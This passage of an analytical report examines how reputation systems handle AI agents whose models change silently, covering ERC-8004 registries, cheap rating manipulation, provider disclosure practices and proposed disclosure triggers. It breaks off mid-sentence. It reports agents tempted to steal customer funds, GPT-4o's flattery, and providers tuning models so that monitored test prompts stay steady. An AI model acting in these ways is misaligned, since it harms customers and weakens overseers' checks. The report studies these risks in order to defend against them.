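A firm can also sell its name. *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001) builds on Tadelis's 1999 work on names as tradeable assets. In its model, clients don't see when a name is sold, so a buyer gets the trust that the seller earned, and a clean record may belong to a firm that bought it. Names are therefore always traded, and their price rises after a success and falls after a failure. Good firms can't set themselves apart by buying the best names.

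Being able to sell a business's name can give an owner close to retirement a reason to keep doing good work. In Tadelis (2002), *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, old and young owners have equally strong incentives because the old will soon sell their names. However, Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation*, point out that owners receive part of the reward for good work only when they sell. Because people value later income less than immediate income, fewer firms enter the market.

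Someone with a bad record can instead start again under a new name. Friedman and Resnick, in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), showed that when new names are easy to get, people can sustain cooperation by treating newcomers badly at first. In a prisoner's dilemma where everyone trusts newcomers, a cheat can defect, change names and defect again, for 5 points a round. If each newcomer must first cooperate for one round while the other side defects, the cheat gets 0 and then 5, an average of 2.5, which is less than the 3 points a round for steady cooperation. But honest newcomers must go through that first round too, and each gets 0 points instead of 3.

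Vial and Zurita (2013), in *Reputation-driven industry dynamics*, found a similar penalty in a competitive market where firms can change names freely. No active firm has a worse reputation than a firm with a new name, because any firm that did would drop its name and start again. The packaging firm therefore has a good reason to keep its sales agent's name when the model changes. If it changed the name, customers would know that something was different, but they would trust the firm only as much as the least trusted suppliers in the market.

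### When it pays to cheat and start again

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents that can abandon an identity cheaply. An agent with a higher score and a longer record attracts more business. If it stays honest, it earns a fee f on every dollar it handles. If it cheats, it takes a share θ of the money it currently holds for customers, then pays to re-enter the market with a poor reputation.

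A better reputation gives the agent more to lose, but also more to steal. When each new rating changes the agent's reputation only slightly and the agent has put down no deposit, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation if

θ > f / (1 − β)

The right-hand side is the present value of future fees on one dollar of regular business. In one of the paper's examples, θ is 0.7, f is 0.06 and β is 0.9, so those fees are worth 60 cents, less than the 70 cents the agent could steal. If β is 0.95 instead, the fees are worth $1.20, and a better reputation makes the agent more reliable.

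The condition shows only whether temptation rises or falls. Whether cheating is profitable also depends on the cost of starting again. Suppose the most business an agent can attract is $100,000 a period, starting again costs $5,000, and a new identity attracts $1,000 of business. With β at 0.9, Gatta and colleagues' formula puts the threshold at about $44,600. An agent stays honest if it attracts less business than that, but does better by stealing if it attracts more.

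The agent could put down a deposit that it loses if it cheats. In this example, a deposit of 10 per cent of the business it handles would be enough to keep it honest, if locking the money up costs 3 per cent of the deposit each period. But larger deposits make honest work less profitable, so an honest agent will invest less in quality.

Gatta and colleagues also found that cheating is generally more attractive when the agent can keep part of its reputation afterwards. This is another reason not to excuse every failure that an operator blames on an update.

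### How updated agents differ from these firms

The theories fit updated agents in two important ways, though their other assumptions fit less well. The purchasing agent sees only results, such as a short delivery, that could have several causes, and it can't see when the provider replaces the model.

In theories with hidden replacements, customers know how often replacements happen and allow for them correctly. A purchasing agent that has never considered that its supplier might be updated would become more and more certain of that supplier over eight good months. Hiding updates from such a customer wouldn't preserve the uncertainty that gives the supplier its incentive.

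In these theories, each new holder is also drawn at random, independently of the old one. A new model version often has the same developer and wrapper as its predecessor, so part of the old record may still apply. How much of it applies varies widely, as the differences between model families in Affonso's games showed.

These theories assume that firms change hands independently of one another, but one provider's release can change thousands of agents at once. This gives customers a clue that the theories leave out. Operators can also choose when to make many of their updates, while the theories treat the timing of a change as random.

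The guarantee for patient firms weakens if replacements are frequent. If an agent changes as often as Composer did, its record is better evidence about the company's training and testing than about any one version.

The largest difference is that a language model has no income of its own to protect. A restaurant owner does, and may work less hard once the regulars are loyal. In the sales agent's case, the packaging firm gets the income, chooses the model and writes the instructions, and the firm usually stays the same when the model changes.

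### Whether disclosure would weaken the incentive

Mailath and Samuelson stress that theories in which a name's holder can change all assume that customers don't see the replacement. If customers' uncertainty about the holder gives the holder a reason to work, operators who announce every update might remove that reason.

In the example with $100 results, suppose customers learn of every replacement at once. Just after an announcement, they give the new holder an even chance of being competent, and a bad result instead of a good one lowers the next price by $19.05, a stronger incentive than the $7.32 with hidden replacements. But customers no longer suspect unannounced changes, so if the holder makes an effort, they will be 99.9 per cent sure of it after about 19 deals on average. A failure then lowers the next price by only 18 cents. Because no hidden replacements can happen during a holder's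 time in charge, customers can foresee that the holder will later slacken, and effort may collapse from the start.

Two other results support the worry. Tadelis found that society can be worse off if clients see names being traded. Mailath and Samuelson describe a theory by Ekmekci in which a ratings agency shows customers only its latest rating and hides the full history. Customers then never learn enough to identify the firm's type, so the firm can keep its reputation permanently.

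Hakenes and Peitz (2007), in *Observable Reputation Trading*, reached the more encouraging result that a visible change of owner need not destroy the value of a name. In their model, customers who see the change may leave, but good new owners buy from good old ones and keep the most valuable customers. All these results concern idealised firms, and they differ because their assumptions differ.

The argument against disclosure is weaker for AI agents because the model and its operator have separate reputations. The model's reputation concerns how a particular version behaves, while the operator's concerns how well it tests new versions and whether it makes good on broken promises. An announced update gives customers a reason to doubt their estimate of the model, but they still have their evidence about the operator.

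Disclosure can even improve that evidence. Suppose the packaging firm changes models four times in a year and its agent breaks promises after three of the changes. Customers who know the dates can see that the firm doesn't test its updates properly. Without the dates, they would see only scattered failures that could be bad luck. Holmstrom found that reputation gives a stronger incentive when results are a more accurate guide to the person behind them, so announcing updates could give the firm more reason to test the next one.

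But customers would have to keep the two reputations separate. If they treated every announced update as a change to a completely new holder, a supplier they were 94.6 per cent sure of would lose about $18 from its price by announcing one, while a supplier they were only 10 per cent sure of would gain $16. Good suppliers would therefore keep quiet about their updates, and bad ones would announce as many as they could, including updates they had not made.

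The argument against disclosure regains some force if the operator can also change without customers knowing, for example by selling the agent along with its name. An operator that customers can't identify has little reputation of its own to lose. Gatta and colleagues distinguish an agent's identity on a network from the person or company accountable for it. ERC-8004, a registry where the agent behind a score can be replaced, records only the network identity. The packaging firm, however, has a warehouse, contracts and a legal name that it can't easily abandon, so it would still have a good deal to lose after telling its customers about a new model.

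## ERC-8004, a registry where the agent behind a score can be replaced

A new customer of the packaging firm, without eight months of orders to go on, might look up the sales agent in a public registry and read other customers' ratings. ERC-8004 is a standard for such registries. It attaches every rating to the agent's identity, which stays the same when the owner replaces the model.

The registries run on blockchains, which are databases that many computers hold in identical copies so that no single company controls them. Anyone can read a blockchain or pay a small fee to add an entry, but nobody can delete an old one. A blockchain can also hold programs, and each registry is one. Ethereum is the best-known blockchain for such programs, and an ERC (Ethereum Request for Comments) is a numbered proposal that developers can discuss and adopt. According to Chain.Love's *ERC-8004*, a guide to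 one team's copy of the code, people from the wallet maker MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase wrote the standard. The registry went live on Ethereum on January 29, 2026, while the standard was still formally a draft.

### What the registry records

The Identity Registry gives each agent a permanent number, an owner and a pointer, as Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Identity Registry* (2026) explains. The owner is the blockchain account that controls the entry. The pointer leads to a file with the agent's name, a description and the internet addresses where other programs can reach its services. The owner can change the pointer to a different file at any time, and can also sell the entry, in which case the agent's ratings go to the buyer.

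The Reputation Registry holds the ratings. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied the version in use on Ethereum and two compatible blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, up to May 13, 2026. A client submits the agent's number, a score and, if it likes, labels for what the score measures, such as "uptime". It can also link to a file with more detail. Any account can rate any agent, except that owners and the accounts they authorise can't rate their own. (An older draft on Ethereum's website limits scores to between 0 and 100 and makes the agent authorise each reviewer. The version in use does neither.)

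A Validation Registry is meant for independent checks of an agent's work, but Xiong and colleagues found no working copy of it on the three blockchains.

A rating doesn't have to state which version of the agent it describes. Chain.Love's guide suggests putting the model and version in the optional detail file, but a customer often doesn't know them. All the models that have run under the same agent number therefore share one record. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should include its operator and its model or software version, not just a name or an account.

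### Keeping the whole record or starting from nothing

*The Shape-Shifting Agent* (Antoine, 2026) describes how an owner could exploit this. An agent that checks blockchain programs for security flaws has a score of 800 and earns $2,000 per audit. Three weeks after a client starts using it, the owner switches to a cheaper, weaker model. The score stays at 800, and the client notices the change only when an audit misses a serious bug. An owner could do the same with a new system prompt that produces plausible reports with less work. An average of all past ratings doesn't account for such a switch, as customers do in the economic models of replaced holders.

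Tying the identity to the agent's description causes the opposite problem. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing a single character gives a completely different hash. Many agents keep their descriptions on IPFS, a storage network where a file's address is its hash. RNWY's *AI Agent Metadata on IPFS*, a page promoting a service that records agents' histories, claims that an agent loses its whole reputation when it updates its description, because the new file has a new hash.

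In ERC-8004 the ratings stay with the agent's number, so this claim is wrong. It would be true of a rating service that identified agents by the hash. Such a service would make an agent start again without ratings after its owner corrected a typo or added a useful feature, so owners would have a reason to leave their descriptions out of date. The service would also not detect a change of model if the owner left the description alone.

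### How much of the old record to keep

ERC-8004 doesn't prescribe a formula for an overall score. The registry can return a plain average of the ratings from reviewers that the reader selects, and it leaves anything more elaborate to outside services. Suppose that one of these services gives each agent a Beta score,

(good + 1) / (total + 2)

where "good" is the number of successful jobs and "total" is the number of all jobs. The purchaser used the same rule earlier to forecast the supplier's next move. An agent with no record scores 0.5, and one with 180 good jobs and 20 bad ones scores 181/202, or 0.896.

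The owner now installs a cheaper model that succeeds 60 per cent of the time. If the whole record carries over, the expected score after n more jobs is

(181 + 0.6n) / (202 + n)

The expected score stays above 0.8 for about 97 jobs. The new model will have failed about 39 of those jobs, while the old one would have failed about 10. A longer record would hide the change for longer. If the agent had started with 1,800 good jobs and 200 bad ones, its expected score would stay above 0.8 for about 997 jobs.

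Suppose instead that the new model is better than the old one and succeeds 95 per cent of the time. If the service erases the record, the expected score is

(1 + 0.95n) / (2 + n)

and it takes about 15 jobs to return to 0.896. That may sound quick, but the agent has to win those jobs with a score that starts at 0.5, the same as a complete stranger's. The 15 jobs are also only an average. The model has a 54 per cent chance of at least one failure in that time, and a single failure would leave it at 0.882.

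A service could also keep part of the record by multiplying the old counts of good and bad jobs by some fraction.

| Share of the old record kept | Score just after the change | Jobs until a 60% model falls to 0.8 | Jobs until a 95% model is back at 0.896 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.896 | 97 | 0 |
| Half | 0.892 | 47 | 8 |
| A tenth | 0.864 | 7 | 14 |
| None | 0.5 | Starts below 0.8 | 15 |

Keeping a tenth works well in this example. The worse model falls to 0.8 after 7 jobs, about three of them failures. The better model needs almost as many jobs to regain its old score as it would after a full reset, but customers are much more likely to hire it in the meantime because it starts at 0.864. Gatta and colleagues distinguish the level of a reputation from its maturity, the amount of evidence behind it. Here the discount barely lowers the level but cuts the evidence from 200 jobs to 20, and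 a service should show customers both.

The right fraction depends on how similar the two versions are. Judging by Affonso's games, most of the old record would still be useful after a change from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, but a change from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would make it badly misleading. Mittal proposes a stricter rule, that all earlier evidence expires when the version changes. Neither a discount nor a reset suits an agent that changes constantly. If a service kept a tenth of the record at each change, an agent retrained every five hours, as Composer was, would lose 99 per cent of it in two cycles.

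### Which changes leave a trace

To discount a record, a rating service has to know that the agent has changed. In the deployed version of ERC-8004, every change of pointer emits an event, a public log entry that other programs can watch for. The entry shows the agent's number, the new pointer and the account that made the change. These events conflict with Antoine's statement that ERC-8004 gives no standard notification when an owner changes an agent's details, so that anyone who wants to know has to keep checking. Xiong and colleagues used the events to reconstruct each agent's full sequence of pointers. Owners can also store short notes about an agent on the blockchain, and changing one emits an event too.

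But some changes don't touch the blockchain at all.

| Change | Trace in the registry |
|---|---|
| New pointer | An event with the new pointer |
| New note on the blockchain, such as a version number | An event with the new note |
| Sale of the entry | An event with the new owner |
| Edited description at the same web address | None |
| New model, prompt or tools behind the same service address | None |

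Whether an edit to an agent's description leaves a trace depends on where the owner keeps the file. On BNB Smart Chain, 81 per cent of agents have the description written into the pointer, so any edit changes the pointer. Editing a file on IPFS gives it a new address, which also requires a new pointer. On Base, 27 per cent of agents use an ordinary web address, where the owner can rewrite the file without changing the pointer. A customer can detect this by saving a hash of the description and comparing it with a hash of the current file.

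The purchasing agent couldn't have detected the change to its supplier in any of these ways. When the provider moved the sales agent to a newer model, the agent's service address and description stayed the same, so if the packaging firm had registered it under ERC-8004, its entry would have been the same on Tuesday as on Monday. In Antoine's example, too, the owner leaves a trace only if they change the entry as well as the model. A lack of events in the log therefore doesn't show that the agent is unchanged.

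An event doesn't show much about the agent's behaviour either. A corrected typo and a new service address both appear as a change of pointer. An honest owner could state the model version in a note on the blockchain and update it with each release. Xiong and colleagues mention "version" as one label for such notes, but the registry doesn't check whether the notes are true.

### A proposed delay

In *ERC-8172*, Cyberpaisa proposes an optional extension that would make owners wait before a new pointer takes effect. The owner queues the new pointer, and the registry publishes the old pointer, the new one and the earliest time the change can take effect. The wait is measured in blocks, the batches in which a blockchain adds entries. The owner can cancel the change during the wait, and anyone can put it into effect afterwards. In Antoine's example, a client learns of a change 300 blocks ahead,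 about an hour on Ethereum.

The client could use that hour to look at the new description and stop sending the agent sensitive files. A marketplace could give the agent no new work until it had tested the new setup. The delay could also help with payments under another proposal, ERC-8183, in which a program holds the money until an evaluator approves the work. If the agent's setup changed during a job, the evaluator could refuse the result.

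Antoine points out several gaps in ERC-8172. It sets no minimum delay, so a registry could set the delay to zero and allow instant changes as long as it announced them. It covers only the pointer, so the owner could still change the notes on the blockchain immediately. The announcement also helps only clients that watch for it, and few have the software to do so.

A larger gap is that the delay wouldn't apply to a new model behind an unchanged service address, which is how most updates would probably reach a counterpart. An owner could also avoid the delay by keeping the description at an ordinary web address and editing it there. A delay can also harm honest owners, who would need to replace the pointer immediately if attackers had taken over one of their agent's service addresses.

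Cyberpaisa proposed the extension in February 2026. In March, according to Antoine, it was waiting for a final reviewer from Ethereum's standards editors. By May, nobody had replied to the announcement on the developers' forum, and no registry appears to have adopted the extension since.

Antoine also recommends relying on endorsements that the owner can't edit. Under another proposal, ERC-8041, an auditing firm could keep its own list of approved agents, and clients would check the list instead of the agent's description. This stops an owner from inventing an endorsement, but an endorsement, like a score, can go out of date if the owner replaces the model after the firm has tested the agent.

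Repeated independent tests could detect a change that leaves no trace in the registry. 林 (2026), in *Pocket Network Foundation 聯手推 ERC-8294，強化以太坊去中心化 AI 代理驗證*, reports that ERC-8294, a draft from June 2026, would let a group of validators check an agent together and let the client require that they belong to different operators. The draft would add a common format for these checks without changing the registry's code. Somebody would still have to pay for the tests and repeat them often enough, because a pass applies only to the model that was running that day.

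### Who writes the ratings

Xiong and colleagues found that few of the ratings can be shown to come from real customers, although the arithmetic so far is based on the assumption that they do. They also found that most of the 173,473 registered agents offer no services.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description and at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
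| Average number of ratings per rated agent | 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of pushing a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Many of the registrations are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53 per cent of agents had no pointer, and 446 bulk transactions had created nearly half of the agents. Owners may legitimately reserve a number for later, but those who fill in the description usually do so within a day, so most of the empty entries will probably stay empty.

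The scores are also hard to compare. Reviewers have used the same field for marks out of 5, marks out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars, so a plain average means very little.

It is also easy to manipulate. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single further rating of

(n + 1)τ − nm

moves the average to any target τ. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero, and the registry accepts numbers far larger than that. Limiting ratings to the range from 0 to 100 would prevent this trick but not a slower version of it. An agent with four ratings that average 85 needs only two more ratings of 100 to reach 90. The typical agent in the study needed just one.

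A single rating costs a fraction of a cent on Base, where the median agent with traceable payments had received $0.70. The rule against rating one's own agent hardly helps, because an owner can rate the agent from a second account.

Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers by grouping those whose accounts had first received money from the same source. A shared source doesn't prove fraud, since a company might open accounts for many honest customers. But in the largest groups, the accounts reviewed long lists of agents one after another, reusing the same scores and labels, which looks much more like a program than like separate customers.

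Removing the flagged ratings left most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base with no ratings. Among agents that still had some, the flagged ratings had raised the typical affected score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, so it is unsafe to assume that fake ratings always raise an agent's score.

More recent figures support the same conclusion. In October 2026, the analytics firm ASPERN counted 941,317 registrations, of which 22 per cent had a readable description. It had read 735,701 ratings, and ten accounts had written 42 per cent of them. Of the 93,000 agents with any rating, 75,042 had ratings from only one account. ASPERN may cover more blockchains than the earlier study, so the difference between the two sets of figures isn't a precise measure of growth.

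### Why version labels can't repair a fabricated score

If every rating named the correct model version, and the rating service reset an agent's score at each change, the owner who had installed the 60 per cent model would start at 0.5. Eight fake good ratings would raise the score to 0.9 for about two cents on Base. Without the reset, the owner could keep the old record and add one fake good rating for each real job. The expected score would then never fall below 0.8, however long the bad model stayed in use.

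Resets can make fabrication more effective, because a few false ratings strongly affect a short record. They also make sabotage cheaper. An improved agent would score 0.83 after completing its first four jobs perfectly, and a competitor could reduce that to 0.5 with four fake bad ratings, for about a cent.

Version labels are useful only if the ratings under them come from real jobs. Xiong and colleagues recommend that each rating refer to a payment or task that others can verify. They would also replace the plain average with a median or something similar, limit the influence of any one reviewer, and make influence over a score more expensive when more money depends on it. Proof of payment wouldn't be enough by itself, because an owner could pay their own agent from a second account and lose only the fees. Xiong and colleagues therefore also want to limit the combined influence of accounts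 funded from the same source.

None of their recommendations would tie a rating to a version, though developers could add this fairly easily. In *ERC-8004*, the standard's discussion thread, a developer of the payment wallet CardZero describes a registry that stores a hash of the scoring rules with each rating, so that readers know how the reviewer arrived at it. A similar field could identify the version that did the job, if the customer had a reliable way to learn which version that was.

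Since the study appeared in June, Ethereum's collection of standards gained two more drafts for agents in October, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards*. ERC-8436 covers group decisions, and ERC-8444 covers how agents point to skills, tasks and identities stored on a blockchain. Neither appears to change how ERC-8004 attaches ratings to an agent.

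## What providers and laws disclose about model changes

A customer can attach a model version to a rating only if somebody discloses which version did the job. The operator knows which model name its agent requests, but often only the provider knows which model runs under that name. In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published the Silent Updates Scorecard, which measures how much of this information outsiders can find.

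### The Silent Updates Scorecard

The scorecard covers nine providers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts, which run models on their own servers for customers. It has 29 questions about version names, change logs, chatbots, retirement, safety tests, repeatable output and outside monitoring, and four more that apply only to hosts.

One person answered all the questions using public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded more than 270 pieces of evidence. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores but didn't score the providers independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would disagree. When the researchers found no provider that met a criterion, they searched further for one before recording a zero.

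| What outsiders can find | Providers |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A change log or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Safety test results with figures | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to request a fixed snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Descriptions of changed behaviour in existing models | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| Changes marked as relevant to safety | 2 of 9 |
| A central list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 of 9 |
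| The exact snapshot used in a safety test | 1 of 9 |
| A way to match a served model to its safety tests | 0 of 9 |
| The snapshot behind the company's own chatbot | 0 of 7 |

The fifth row has two numbers because the paper's text has "four of nine" but the score beside it is 3/9. Either way, most of the providers announce new models but don't describe how existing ones have changed.

The average provider earned 16.4 of 37 possible points. OpenAI earned the most (23) and Meta the fewest (8), though Meta restricted access to its API for part of the study. Cohere earned 22, but its percentage was slightly higher than OpenAI's because it has no comparable chatbot and two questions didn't apply to it. These scores measure only what is visible from outside. A company with a low score may keep excellent internal records, but those don't help a counterpart.

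### Matching a safety test to the model in use

Seven providers publish safety results with figures, but none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the results describe the model they are using. To confirm this, an outsider would need to link the model name the API returns, the snapshot the provider tested, and the usage policy that applied to that snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall call this link a chain of custody.

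GPT-5 is one of the best documented models in the sample. OpenAI published a 40-page system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, with separate results for several variants. In the card, OpenAI calls the tested systems gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. API customers can request a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI doesn't state in the card which snapshot produced the results. Its usage policies apply to its whole service, so they don't identify the version either.

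An outsider could try to repeat the tests on the dated snapshot and compare the scores, but OpenAI plans to shut that snapshot down on December 11, 2026. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated access after that, but an ordinary auditor will no longer be able to call the model.

Anthropic comes closest to completing the chain. It states that it tested the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, and customers can request that snapshot by name. But some results for dangerous abilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards, so they don't all describe the model that customers get. Customers also have to trust the company that the name in an API response matches the model that produced it.

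Companies that host the same model can also differ in how they run it, what they disclose, and when they retire it. By default, Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI's models with a content filter that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. Together AI states the number format in which it runs OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but Groq doesn't. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September 10. Two agents using the same model name through different hosts could therefore behave differently, or one could lose the model months before the other.

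Independent testing could fill some of these gaps, but providers often restrict it. Six of the nine have contract terms that forbid benchmarking or could plausibly be used to block it. Cohere, which has the highest percentage on the scorecard, explicitly prohibits benchmarking. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause about competing products, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

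Some newer models are also harder to monitor. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, doesn't return log-probabilities or let customers set the temperature. The cheapest ways for outsiders to detect a model change depend on one or the other.

### Eleven models behind deepseek-chat

DeepSeek's *Change Log* shows that a provider can repeatedly change the model behind a name while the name stays the same. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten releases under deepseek-chat, and DeepSeek then moved the name to an eleventh model in April 2026.

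| Date | Model behind deepseek-chat | Main changes listed |
|---|---|---|
| May 17, 2024 | V2-0517 | Better at following instructions |
| June 28, 2024 | V2-0628 | Better reasoning and role-play |
| September 5, 2024 | V2.5 | Merged with the coding model |
| December 10, 2024 | V2.5-1210 | Better mathematics, coding and writing |
| December 26, 2024 | V3 | None in the entry |
| March 24, 2025 | V3-0324 | Better reasoning, writing and tool calls |
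| August 21, 2025 | V3.1 | Better at agent tasks |
| September 22, 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | Less mixing of Chinese and English |
| September 29, 2025 | V3.2-Exp | None in the entry |
| December 1, 2025 | V3.2 | None in the entry |
| April 24, 2026 | V4-Flash | None specific to the switch |

Someone who dealt with an agent running on deepseek-chat from May to December 2025 would have encountered five models, one of which lasted only a week.

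DeepSeek published a name and a date for each of these updates, so they weren't silent by Abraham and Bucknall's definition. An operator who read the log could have connected a change in its agent with a release. But the entries mostly list improvements and test scores, and none describes an old behavior that customers might want back. For example, a provider could accurately describe a model as "better at following instructions" even if the model had begun to interpret "keep quotes current" as an order to reprice every hour.

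By contrast, OpenAI's entry for the October 7, 2026, update of chat-latest gives a date but doesn't name the new snapshot or describe how it behaves. Judged by that entry alone, the update would count as silent, even though OpenAI announced it.

DeepSeek scheduled deepseek-chat to be retired on July 24, 2026, but has continued the practice under newer names. On July 31, it replaced the model behind deepseek-v4-flash with one of the same size and design that had gone through new post-training, the stage after a model's basic training. On September 10, it retired that model too and temporarily routed the name to V4.1 Flash. In less than five months, the name deepseek-v4-flash had therefore referred to three different models, and the third was not a V4 model.

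DeepSeek's log improved in one respect in October, when the company announced that its website and app had moved to V4.1-Flash-1017, the same dated version as the API. When Abraham and Bucknall scored the providers, none of the seven with a suitable chatbot disclosed which dated version the chatbot ran.

### What providers promise about fixed names

A better-informed operator would request a fixed model name, but providers mean different things by "fixed". Mistral AI's *Model lifecycle policy* is the plainest, stating for each stage of a model's life whether the company allows silent updates. It allows them for experimental and preview models but not for generally available ones. The alias mistral-medium-latest can move to any newer generation and mistral-medium-3 can move within its generation, but mistral-medium-3-5 is fixed. Mistral warns that the moving aliases can expose customers to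 silent changes in behaviour and price.

Google's guide to model names was less definite in July 2026, stating that stable models "usually don't change". It promised two weeks' notice by email before a "latest" alias moves to another model. Yet on October 8, 2026, according to its change log, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash, a stable model released eight weeks earlier, to gemini-3.8-flash. The log contains no earlier warning. Operators who had avoided the "latest" alias to get a more stable model may therefore have had less notice than those who used it.

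Google Cloud, the company's service for businesses, publishes a list of a kind that only two providers on the scorecard have. In May 2026, its table matched gemini-2.0-flash to gemini-2.0-flash-001, which helps a customer identify the version. But it matched gemini-2.5-pro and two other names to themselves, which helps much less.

Model names are confusing even for specialists. Abraham and Bucknall list claude-sonnet-4-6 as an alias in one part of their paper but correctly treat it as a snapshot in another.

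Providers also promise some notice before they retire a model:

| Provider | Name that can move | Name meant to stay fixed | Stated notice before retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | chat-latest | gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 6 months |
| Mistral | mistral-medium-latest | mistral-medium-3-5 | 6 months |
| Anthropic | claude-sonnet-4-5 | claude-sonnet-4-6 | 60 days |
| Google | gemini-flash-latest | gemini-3.8-flash | None for stable models |

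The notice periods are for generally available models, and those for Anthropic and Google come from Facchini, who reviewed the documents and contracts of five providers and the host Together AI in October 2026. He could compare promised notice with actual notice in two cases. Mistral, for mistral-large-2411, and OpenAI, for GPT-4.1, each gave three months instead of the promised six. OpenAI allows itself to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons, but it gave no reason in this case.

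None of the contracts Facchini read guarantees that a model will stay the same or that the company will announce changes to it. Anthropic's 60-day notice period, for example, appears in its documentation but not in its commercial terms. A customer who objects to a change can usually leave but can't insist on keeping the old model.

Retirement dates could still be useful to a counterpart. OpenAI emails customers actively using a model, lists the date on a public page and adds it to the model's entry in the API, where a program can read it. A purchasing agent that knew its supplier ran on GPT-4.1 could predict that the supplier would almost certainly change models by January 14, 2027, and could keep extra stock that month. However, the operator may switch at any time before that date.

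How a provider handles requests to a retired model also affects how a counterpart learns of the change. At Mistral, these requests return an error, so an agent that depends on the model stops working until someone chooses a replacement. With a redirect like Google's, the agent keeps working but may behave differently. This is more convenient for the operator, but a counterpart can more easily interpret an agent's silence than its broken promises. Together AI's stated notice for a redirect is three days.

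Providers can change the systems around a model without changing its name. According to Facchini, OpenAI states that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output. Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 on July 1, 2026, with a new safety filter and the same weights. In its guide to model names, Anthropic tells customers that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause if a previously stable model begins to behave differently. This advice is useful to an operator, who knows that the name hasn't changed, but a counterpart would first have to rule out a new model, a new prompt and a change in the operator's intentions.

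### Replicate's content hashes

Replicate, one host on the scorecard, already identifies models more precisely. It identifies each version by a hash of its contents and keeps older versions available under their hashes. According to Replicate's *Model versions*, developers publish a new version when they retrain a model, fix a bug in its code or update other software it depends on. Someone who tests a version can record its hash and request exactly the same version a year later.

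Abraham and Bucknall take this as proof that fixed identification is practical, and conclude that its absence elsewhere doesn't reflect a basic technical limit. They argue similarly that since Together AI discloses the number format of each model, the other six hosts, which don't, probably could too.

However, Replicate also maintains more than 100 "official" models, which it keeps up to date and customers can call by name without specifying a version. Customers who do this have the same problem as with any other alias. Even when a customer specifies a version by its hash, the hash only identifies a package of files. The customer sees only the answers, so they still have to trust the host to run the right package.

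Closed providers could publish hashes without revealing their weights, because nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash. A hash of the weights alone would stay the same if the provider changed the system prompt or a filter, so the provider would need to hash those too, together with the weights or separately. As with an event in the ERC-8004 registry, the purchasing agent could learn from a new hash that something had changed, but not how its supplier would now behave.

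### Three triggers for disclosure

Providers could avoid sending customers trivial notices by disclosing only the changes that matter, but someone has to decide which changes those are. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with its own duty. They tie two of the duties to the EU AI Act and its accompanying Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
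|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in test scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the model again under Article 55 of the Act, and perhaps reconsider its legal status under Article 25 |
| Drift | A measurable shift in answers to a large set of prompts | Update the documentation under the Code of Practice |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

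Retrieval here means the part of a system that looks up documents for the model, and a tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens. The paper suggests kinds of threshold but leaves regulators to set the values.

The component trigger is the most useful for cases like those of 2025 and 2026. It would have required Anthropic to disclose both the lower reasoning effort in Claude Code and the instruction to be brief, regardless of what the company's tests had shown. It would have helped less with the memory bug, because memory isn't on the list and, even if it were, Anthropic would have logged the intended change rather than the bug.

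GPT-4o's flattery would have been harder to catch. The component trigger doesn't cover new weights, and a capability trigger based on tests like OpenAI's own might have missed the problem too. A drift trigger could have detected the new tone if the prompts had included personal questions that invited flattery. But it would only have led to an update to the documentation, which few ChatGPT users would have read.

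For an agent that learns continually, the drift trigger would need a fixed baseline, such as the last documented version, to catch gradual changes. Suppose the provider must write a new entry when some behaviour has changed by more than 5 per cent, and a new checkpoint every five hours shifts that behaviour by 1 per cent in the same direction. The sixth update would cross the threshold, so the provider would write an entry about every 30 hours. That is manageable, and each entry would describe a change large enough to matter to customers.

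The main objection is that providers would tune their models to the test. If a provider knows which prompts determine whether it must report a change, it can keep the answers to those prompts steady while other answers shift. Abraham and Bucknall accept this objection and suggest changing the prompts regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret prompts, though they expect these measures only to reduce the problem.

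A simple calculation shows why secret prompts would help. Suppose an update changes the answers to 1 per cent of all the prompts people send, but to none in the published test. The published test will then show no change however often the provider runs it. If an outside tester instead draws 300 fresh prompts at random, the chance of including at least one affected prompt is

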